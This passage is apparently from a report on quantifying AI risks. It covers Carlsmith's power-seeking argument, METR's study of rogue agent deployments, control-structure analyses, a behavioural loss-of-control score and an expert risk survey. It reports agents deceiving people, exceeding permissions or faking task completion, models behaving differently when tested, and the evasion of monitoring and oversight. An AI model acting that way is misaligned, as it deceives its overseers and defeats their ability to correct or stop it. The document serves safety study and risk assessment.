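Confirming such a rate by watching one aircraft would take about 114,000 years of flying, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, much as reactor analysts do. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, so safety does not depend on the calculation alone.

AI regulators could copy this procedure by choosing a tolerable total risk and dividing it among the pathways to catastrophe. They would have to do so without a long accident record, component failure rates or a credible count of those pathways. They would also need to decide what the limit applies to. Aviation's limit is per flight hour, so the number of accidents it allows grows with the amount of flying. Similarly, a limit of $1 billion a year in expected harm per AI model would allow 20 models to add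 a total of $20 billion a year.

### Should a risk estimate decide a release?

The main argument for risk thresholds is that a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. A developer who sets a capability threshold has already made a judgement about harm, and a risk threshold makes that judgement explicit. It also lets a government decide how much risk the public should bear, while engineers decide how to stay within that limit. Risk thresholds also take safeguards into account. In the cyber calculation, the same model adds over 400 times as much harm with open weights as with vetted access, and testing the model alone cannot show this difference.

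Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), but think that current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases directly. A developer under commercial pressure could also choose favourable inputs. For example, using the low end of the published range for cybercrime instead of the high end would cut the estimated harm to a tenth.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. Suppose analysts estimate that a public model adds $0.4 billion of harm a year if it completes 10% of attacks on a cyber range, $1 billion if it completes 30%, and $4 billion if it completes 60%. Under a $1 billion limit, the capability threshold would be 30%. Critics could dispute the estimates before any particular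 release was at stake, and testers would then check whether each new model reached 30%. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators should eventually set the limits.

This compromise is sensible, but it works only if the estimated harm depends on the ability that testers measure. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the harm hardly depends on it. A model that never completes the cyber range still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm with public access, while one that always completes it adds only about $0.4 billion with vetted access. Whatever the score, public release exceeds the $1 billion limit and vetted release meets it, so the limit cannot be used to set the capability threshold. They instead chose their threshold because no model before 2026 had completed the range, and they say it would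 stand even if the dollar figures changed. To derive a threshold from the harm, they would need a test of how much a model helps ordinary fraudsters, who account for most of the added damage.

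## Loss of control: assessments with and without probabilities

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. The definition affects any probability estimate, because an AI agent is far more likely to exceed its permissions briefly than to become impossible to shut down.

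No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so analysts lack the past cases they could start from with ransomware. The absence of cases is also weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, three years without such an event would rule out only rates above about one a year, and those years would be a poor guide to later, more capable systems. Tests are an uncertain substitute, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

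Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantitative modelling fails at every stage for loss of control. Analysts have no agreed list of the steps that lead to it, no past rate of catastrophes, and only immature tests of how models tend to behave. SaferAI, where one of the study's authors works, also treats loss of control differently from cyber attack. Its approach to loss of control is "more qualitative", according to a reply on its behalf in the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

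### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already estimated the probability that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined this as an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could realistically have. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans. More power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from its developer's may try to gain it.

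He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show the effect of moving every estimate by 15 percentage points, with estimates capped at 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 50% | 80% |
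| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
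| All six | 5% | 0.8% | 18% |

The central estimate is the product of the six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Few people could justify choosing 40% over 25% or 55% for a question like the third premise, yet the highest total in the table is more than 20 times the lowest. Carlsmith found a similar spread, from about 1% to about 40%, when he tried his own low and high values. He also reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

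His reasons have changed less than his overall estimate, and a critic can dispute them one at a time. For the third premise, he expected ordinary testing to expose many power-seeking systems before anyone deployed them, but thought some might hide their aims and competition might push companies to take the risk. For the fifth, he noted $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and that a disaster of that size could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans.

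Readers can also update the calculation with new evidence. A reader who thinks that such systems already exist and that companies have strong reasons to build them can set the first two premises to 100%, which raises the total to about 10%. If power-seeking AI did $1 trillion of damage, that would in effect confirm the first four premises, and the total would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

In an interactive version of the model, users can enter their own probabilities, compare them with those of expert reviewers, and add a range of uncertainty to each. Adding ranges can lower the median estimate of risk without changing the average. Suppose an argument has two steps, and for each an assessor gives equal weight to 10% and 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is also 25%, but their median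 is 9%. An assessor who reported the median would make the risk look lower just because they were uncertain about it. The average is the right figure for calculating expected harm.

### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objected that the method pushes the estimate down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares put the risk at 77% using a three-premise version of the argument, and at 69% when he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises.

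He also argued that later probabilities should rise sharply once the earlier steps have come true, because whatever caused the first surprises probably makes the next ones likelier. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and an assessor who multiplies these gets 12.5%. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

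(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365

An assessor can get the same answer from a chain, but only by raising the second probability to 82% and the third to 89%, because the first step, if it happens, is strong evidence that the systems are hard to control. Ignoring that evidence is the same error as treating two reactor pumps with a shared weakness as independent.

Carlsmith had warned about this bias, but he replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A shorter argument would only hide how much has to happen for the prediction to come true. His three-premise version also gave about 5%, but that agreement is weak support because he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions.

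Soares proposed a different check, writing a chain for survival as well. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. An assessor who accepted both this chain and the 5% chance of catastrophe would leave 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for, so at least one of the chains must omit ways of reaching its outcome. Carlsmith thought the survival chain did, because humanity might survive without all three conditions. He accepted that his own chain also omitted some routes to catastrophe, but doubted that they accounted for most of the risk. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also objects that the argument concerns avoiding a catastrophe, when the harder task is reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

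The objection does not show that 5% is too low. A long chain does not distort the estimate if the assessor updates fully at every step, but readers cannot easily tell from the final number whether that happened. As in the dispute over SaferAI's cyber models, getting the estimate in more than one form and investigating any gap between the results is worthwhile.

### One month inside four companies

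METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a much narrower risk over a much shorter time. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also considered how well such a deployment could withstand the companies' security and monitoring. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

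Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means:** On work whose results are cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.
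- **Motive:** Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring varied in quality and had weaknesses, but it caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard problems, which made it likely that monitoring their reasoning would work.

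METR gave little weight to tests of a model's inclination to misbehave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. This partly avoids the problem of models behaving differently when tested, but it depends on the companies noticing and reporting incidents.

METR concluded that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It gave no probability for either judgement, so "plausibly" is as hard to use in a calculation as the verbal ratings in Anthropic's risk reports.

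The second judgement is more useful because it puts an upper limit on how bad the outcome could have been. According to METR, agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In an event tree, this claim would apply to the later branches, where the company has already begun to investigate or respond. An earlier branch would cover whether the company begins in time, and METR's summary gives no figure for that chance.

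The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information. They could also redact that information, and METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. For drawing conclusions about the whole industry, the option to withdraw unannounced is the most serious of these weaknesses, because the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to use it.

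METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Its conclusion therefore holds only for a limited time, and a company deciding whether to keep using such agents should take that into account.

### Accidents in which no part fails

A company can lose control of its agents even if every safeguard works as designed. Suppose an agent's harmful change takes effect after ten minutes, but the alert, the meeting and the order to stop the agent take an hour. A fault tree that lists only broken components would miss this accident, because the alert was correct and the staff followed the procedure.

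Analysts use systems-safety methods to look for such problems in the control structure, which consists of the people and systems that give orders, the processes they control, and the information that comes back. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applied one of these methods to AI. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied three such methods to an invented but typical developer that uses an AI agent to write code, and whose safeguards they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

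One of the three methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether a planned control structure is complete. It produced about 50 findings. Public documents described four important tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model, without naming anyone to perform them. They named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody with the same authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but outsiders cannot check.

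Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how an order could be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues traced late orders to slow decision procedures and to warnings that waited in a queue or never arrived. The remedy might be to let one engineer stop an agent without calling a meeting first, which nobody would discover by testing the model itself.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in people's work. A company might grant exceptions to its rules, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and let the number of code changes grow faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them weaken control. Suppose, for illustration, that four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes. All four would miss the same change 1 time in 10,000. If each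 miss rate rose to 30% because staff were busy, each check would still catch 70% of dangerous changes, but all four would miss the same one about 1 time in 120, which is 81 times as often.

A sudden change of model could have a similar effect, because the company set its safeguards for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower problem. As an agent writes more of a company's code, tests and documentation, its mistakes become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.

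The methods had several limitations. FRAM practitioners are supposed to observe real work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how companies intend to work. FRAM also assumes that technology behaves predictably, which they had to set aside for an AI agent. It further assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover a model that deliberately works against its safeguards, the central danger in Carlsmith's argument. Different analysts might also draw the control structure differently and find different hazards.

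Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings. They wrote that without a company's internal records, estimates of likelihood and severity would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". This is a sound reason to leave out probabilities, but a manager with 50 findings and no ranking still has to decide where to begin. Some measures are easy to choose because they take little effort, such as naming a person who can pause a model. For the rest, the study recommends that companies track figures such as the delay between an alert and a response, how long exceptions to the rules have been in place, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Companies could publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor.

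### Thirteen measurements and one score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took a numerical approach. They used 29 tasks to score 13 AI models on 13 aspects of behaviour and ability, each from 0 to 1. Five aspects, such as power-seeking and telling users what they want to hear, describe a misaligned motive (*M*). Three describe a capability for harm (*C*), and five describe a capacity to evade monitoring (*E*). The researchers averaged the aspects in each group and multiplied the three averages:

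score = *M* × *C* × *E*

For example, a model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.112. The 13 real models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out a specified harmful act and a monitoring system missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

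These results are encouraging, but 13 models are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the main correlation would be wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, even if the models were independent, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers also built each simulated scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three groups, and some of the instructions steered the model towards the harmful act. The simulations were therefore not a fully separate test of the idea behind the score.

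Huang and colleagues describe the score as measuring "proximity to the conditions" in which loss of control could occur, not the probability that it will. The score does not match the failure rate in their own simulations either, where the model Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases although no model scored above 0.17. The correlation of 0.84 cannot be used to convert scores into probabilities, because it would be the same if failures in real use were 1,000 times rarer than in the simulations for every model.

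The formula has other weaknesses. One test that counts towards a misaligned motive measures how often a model asks for missing information when a request is ambiguous, but most users would want it to ask. Averaging can also hide a serious danger. A model that can defeat oversight with complete reliability in one of the five ways tested, but has no skill at the other four, would score only 0.2 for evasion, though one way might be enough. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a model with no misaligned motive scores zero, even if its developer's safeguards are drifting in the way Carlucci and colleagues describe.

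The separate measurements are more informative than the total. On average the models scored 0.71 for awareness of their situation but only 0.21 for sabotaging oversight, so most recognised monitoring far more than they acted against it. Huang and colleagues also used the measurements to decide how to retrain Qwen3.5-27B. Retraining it on the three motives for which it had scored worst cut its failure rate from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. Retraining it on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but harmed its other skills more. When they also told the monitor about the model's weaknesses, the rate fell to 22%.

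### What each assessment is good for

A decision-maker can use these four assessments for different purposes, and each would respond to different evidence.

| Assessment | What it makes explicit | Possible use | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six premises and a probability for each | Deciding how much society should spend on prevention | Proof that powerful systems can be made safe, or a very costly failure |
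| METR | Means, motive and opportunity during one month | Deciding how far to trust agents inside a company | Agents that are better at stealth, or reasoning that monitors can no longer read |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Who controls what, and where information arrives late | Fixing procedures and assigning authority | A company's records of alerts, delays and exceptions |
| Huang and colleagues | Thirteen measurements for each model | Comparing models and choosing what to retrain | New test results, or failures in real use that do not follow the scores |

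Only Carlsmith's assessment produces a probability of catastrophe, and that probability is too broad to guide a decision about a single release. His 5% covers every AI system that anyone might build before 2070. To compare its next model with a risk threshold, a company would need to know how much that model adds to the total risk, and the six premises don't cover this.

METR's assessment is closer to a decision that companies face. A company has a reason to keep using agents that cannot survive a determined effort to remove them, provided it keeps the staff, access and authority to make that effort. Carlucci and colleagues' control structure could help the company check that it has all three.

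## Ranking AI risks: a survey of 272 experts

Nobody can study every AI risk as closely as METR studied rogue deployments, so developers and governments have to decide which to address first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk on a common scale. These are the subdomains of the AI risk repository, which range from toxic content and loss of privacy to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

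### Who took part and what they answered

Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance or risk to qualify. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The participants came from 37 countries, but about 79% were from North America or Europe, and only nine worked for leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or their interpretation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

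The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds of ratings and written comments between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the survey asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. The experts divided 100 points among five levels. Unlike SaferAI's experts, who followed the IDEA protocol, they did not give a range for each probability. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale, which covers ten types of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

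| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
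| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any type reached. They answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

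### The results

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on the five-point scale, and these came top:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
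| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. With mitigation, five risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance.

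The top five risks are practically tied, with average severities within 0.05 points of each other. Different groups of experts rated them, so the order may partly reflect who answered. The order also depends on the measure. False information would drop out of the top five if the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe, because misalignment and environmental harm each had about a 17% chance before mitigation.

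Average severity is also a poor substitute for expected harm, because it treats the five levels as equally spaced. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, while another is equally likely to cause level 1 or level 5 harm. Both have an average severity of 3. But measured in deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million.

Saeri and colleagues also let all the experts choose the three risks that worried them most, whatever their speciality. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by power centralisation, with 24%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The experts may have been reacting to well-publicised risks outside their own fields, or worrying about harms that the scale measures poorly.

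With mitigation, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, twice as much as their estimate for environmental harm. This is weak evidence that the danger from competition is easier to reduce, because the survey deliberately left "pragmatic" mitigation vague and the experts may have had different policies in mind.

### Do 18 chances of 10% add up to 85%?

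If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advise against combining the figures in this way, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

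One disaster can belong to several categories. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model without adequate safeguards, a weak regulator fails to stop it, and criminals use the model for a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The attack could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the 18 categories described only three independent disasters, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 27%. With six such disasters, it would be 47%.

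The published averages are consistent with an overall chance of catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. The chance would be 21.5% if every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, and 100% if the categories overlapped as little as possible.

The experts also disagreed about whether to count a cause separately from its effects. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because they thought its consequences belonged under other risks. To calculate the total risk, analysts would need to draw the pathways from causes to disasters, mark the causes that pathways share, and count each disaster once.

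### A million deaths or $100 billion

The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is much higher for deaths than for financial damage. The PRA for AI framework equates one death with $10 million of damage, so a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the survey's financial threshold of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to count as a catastrophe. A 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore be mostly a chance of very large financial losses.

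The team originally set the limit at $10 billion but raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one participant asked where to put them.

It is also unclear whether the losses must come from a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as an event, but the survey asked about harm over five years. One participant argued that cyber attacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing the $100 billion by five. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as in the baseline behind the proposed risk thresholds, AI would need to cause only 4% of it to do $100 billion of damage in five years.

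An average can conceal such a difference in interpretation. Suppose a fifth of the experts add up losses over five years and put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, while the rest imagine a single disaster and put it at 4%:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 4% ≈ 21%

This is the survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, but in the example nobody believes it.

The scale doesn't specify what to compare the harm with. One participant noted that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion and counts as catastrophic, even if society as a whole is better off. Another described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants. It is unclear whether an assessor should count all the resulting deaths or only those that the most likely alternative would have prevented.

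### Worried experts and small probabilities

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study AI risk and agree to answer a survey about it may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own speciality. They add that their participants have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists in earlier research often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who do have such a record.

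The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a rough check from another panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, and the superforecasters' answers give about 18%. Both figures cover every AI cause and count events with as few as 50 deaths, yet they are lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

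Several differences between the two surveys could explain the gap. The institute asked about a single event and reported medians. Saeri and colleagues included harms such as the loss of democracy and reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise. The choice of experts probably does not fully explain the gap, because the institute's superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than its experts about this event.

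The definition of catastrophe makes a much larger difference. The institute's median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly.

The format may also have inflated small probabilities. An expert who had no idea and divided the points equally would give catastrophe a 20% probability. Most experts evidently did not do this for the top risks, because the average severity would then have been 3 instead of 3.5. But people tend to choose round numbers, and an expert who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 but enters 5 points because that seems small has overstated it by a factor of 50. One participant wondered how much this habit contributed to shifts of 5 or 10 points between the two scenarios. It might also help explain why no risk fell below 5%, but this cannot be confirmed from the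 averages alone.

The 95% intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so they do not account for errors that all the experts share.

Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They use 10% only as a reference level, because small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk governance frameworks. That comparison is premature, because it is meaningful only if the probability is roughly right and "catastrophe" means the same thing in the survey and the frameworks. But even if the estimates were ten times too high, a 2% chance of a disaster that kills a million people would justify a large effort to prevent it.

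### Four ways to rank three risks

A ranking helps people decide how to use limited money and staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this decision as ranking efforts to reduce risk, which can give a different order from ranking the risks themselves. The Delphi study ranks risks only by how dangerous they seem. Its authors note that they did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

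Three invented risks show how much the choice of rule matters. The probabilities cover five years, and $1 billion is available for each prevention programme.

| Risk | Probability | Damage if it happens | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100% | $60 billion | Cuts the damage by 10% |
| Power grid failure | 10% | $200 billion | Cuts the probability by half |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | $30 trillion | Cuts the probability by 5% on average |

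The expected harm from a pandemic, for example, is 0.001 × $30 trillion, or $30 billion. The programme averts 5% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is $1.50 for each dollar spent. Each of the four rules gives a different order:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Fraud, $60 billion | Pandemic, $30 billion | Grid, $20 billion |
| Worst case | Pandemic, $30 trillion | Grid, $200 billion | Fraud, $60 billion |
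| Chance of damage above $100 billion | Grid, 10% | Pandemic, 0.1% | Fraud, 0% |
| Harm averted per dollar | Grid, $10 | Fraud, $6 | Pandemic, $1.50 |

Ranking by worst case ignores probability, so an assessor can move any risk to the top by imagining a bad enough outcome. Ranking by the chance of passing a limit ignores how far the damage goes beyond it, and depends heavily on where the limit is. If the limit were $50 billion, fraud would move from last place to first. The risk level table in the PRA for AI framework also builds in a trade-off between probability and severity that its users may not agree with.

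Harm averted per dollar is the best of the four measures for dividing a budget, although the second billion dollars spent on the grid would probably avert less harm than the first. A government might also reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster from which society could not recover. It should state how much extra weight it gives such disasters, so that critics can see whether the ranking depends on that weight.

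### Which test to run first

Sometimes it is better to pay for more information before choosing. Suppose the government can afford only one of the three programmes. On current estimates, it would choose to protect the grid, averting $10 billion of expected harm. But the 5% average for the pandemic programme combines a 10% chance that the programme halves the probability of a pandemic with a 90% chance that it does nothing. If it works, it averts $15 billion, $5 billion more than the grid programme.

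A perfect test would therefore change the government's choice one time in ten. Its value is the chance of changing the decision multiplied by the gain from doing so:

0.1 × ($15 billion − $10 billion) = $0.5 billion

Now suppose the government is also unsure whether the fraud programme would cut losses by 5% or by 15%. The fraud programme would avert either $3 billion or $9 billion, and the grid programme is better in both cases. Testing the fraud programme would therefore not change this decision, even though fraud causes the most expected harm. Assessors should test first where an answer would most change what they do, taking account of the test's reliability and cost.

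If a regulator would demand safeguards for any risk above 5%, it gains nothing from learning whether the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is 12% or 21%. It would gain more from learning whether the surveyed experts meant one enormous attack or many small ones, because the first calls for protecting infrastructure and the second for fighting ordinary crime. Asking the experts a follow-up question would take little effort.

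### Choices that come before the probabilities

Ziosi and colleagues note that organisations decide at the planning stage which impacts to emphasise, whom to consult and how much risk to accept. These decisions can partly determine a ranking before anyone estimates a probability.

One such decision is which harms count as equally bad. The Delphi scale puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the equivalent might be closer to 100 million, which would make power centralisation look much worse compared with risks that mainly cause financial losses.

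The survey's 24 risks include the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of its ten types of harm covers harm to AI systems. The experts were instructed to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. The risk received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warn against interpreting them as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. One participant thought that the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might far exceed that of all factory farming.

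The scale also ignores differences between human victims. One participant mentioned a 2022 cyber attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and families separated by war. A leak of identifiable data on the same number of supermarket customers would get the same privacy rating. A company that ranked risks by the harm to itself could also rank them differently from a regulator concerned with the public. The experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data to be the least vulnerable.

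The ranking also depends on the period covered. Suppose one danger has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, starting now, while another cannot occur for five years and then has a 5% chance each year. The first is more likely to cause a disaster within five years (about 10% against zero), but the second is more likely to do so within 20 years (54% against 33%). A survey covering only the years to 2030 would rank the second danger last, even if every expert knew exactly how likely it was to occur later.

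## What a quantified framework would need

The 272 surveyed experts gave probabilities without a shared model of how each harm would occur, so a critic cannot trace a disputed figure to a particular step. Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met at a workshop to discuss what better models would require. Jackson and colleagues' account of the workshop compares two proposals for building such models and lists what both still lack.

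### Two ways to build the model

One proposal is the scenario method that Murray and colleagues used for the nine cyber-attack models. Analysts estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack step by step. Most models of this kind treat the estimates as independent, although a model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that might rise and fall together.

The other proposal starts from the decision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest that analysts break a statement of intolerable risk into variables and connect them in a Bayesian network. Each variable has a few possible states, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it influences. The analysts then fill in a probability for every combination of influences, as in this invented example:

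| AI writes expert-level scams | Email filters work well | Chance that fraud losses double |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |

Suppose the analysts think there is a 30% chance that AI can write such scams and a 60% chance that the filters work well. The overall chance that losses double is:

0.3 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

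If a test then shows that AI can write the scams, the figure rises to 40%. A regulator who had set the limit at 25% would know that the risk now exceeded it. The network also works backward. If losses doubled, the probability that AI can write the scams would rise from 30% to 77%.

The arrows cannot form a loop, so a simple network cannot show defenders reacting to attackers who then change their methods. The tables also grow quickly. A variable with five influences, each with four possible states, needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts would have to estimate most of them. The network also doesn't remove vague wording. The sample threshold in the proposal includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and nobody can calculate the probability of such a shift until someone defines "dramatic".

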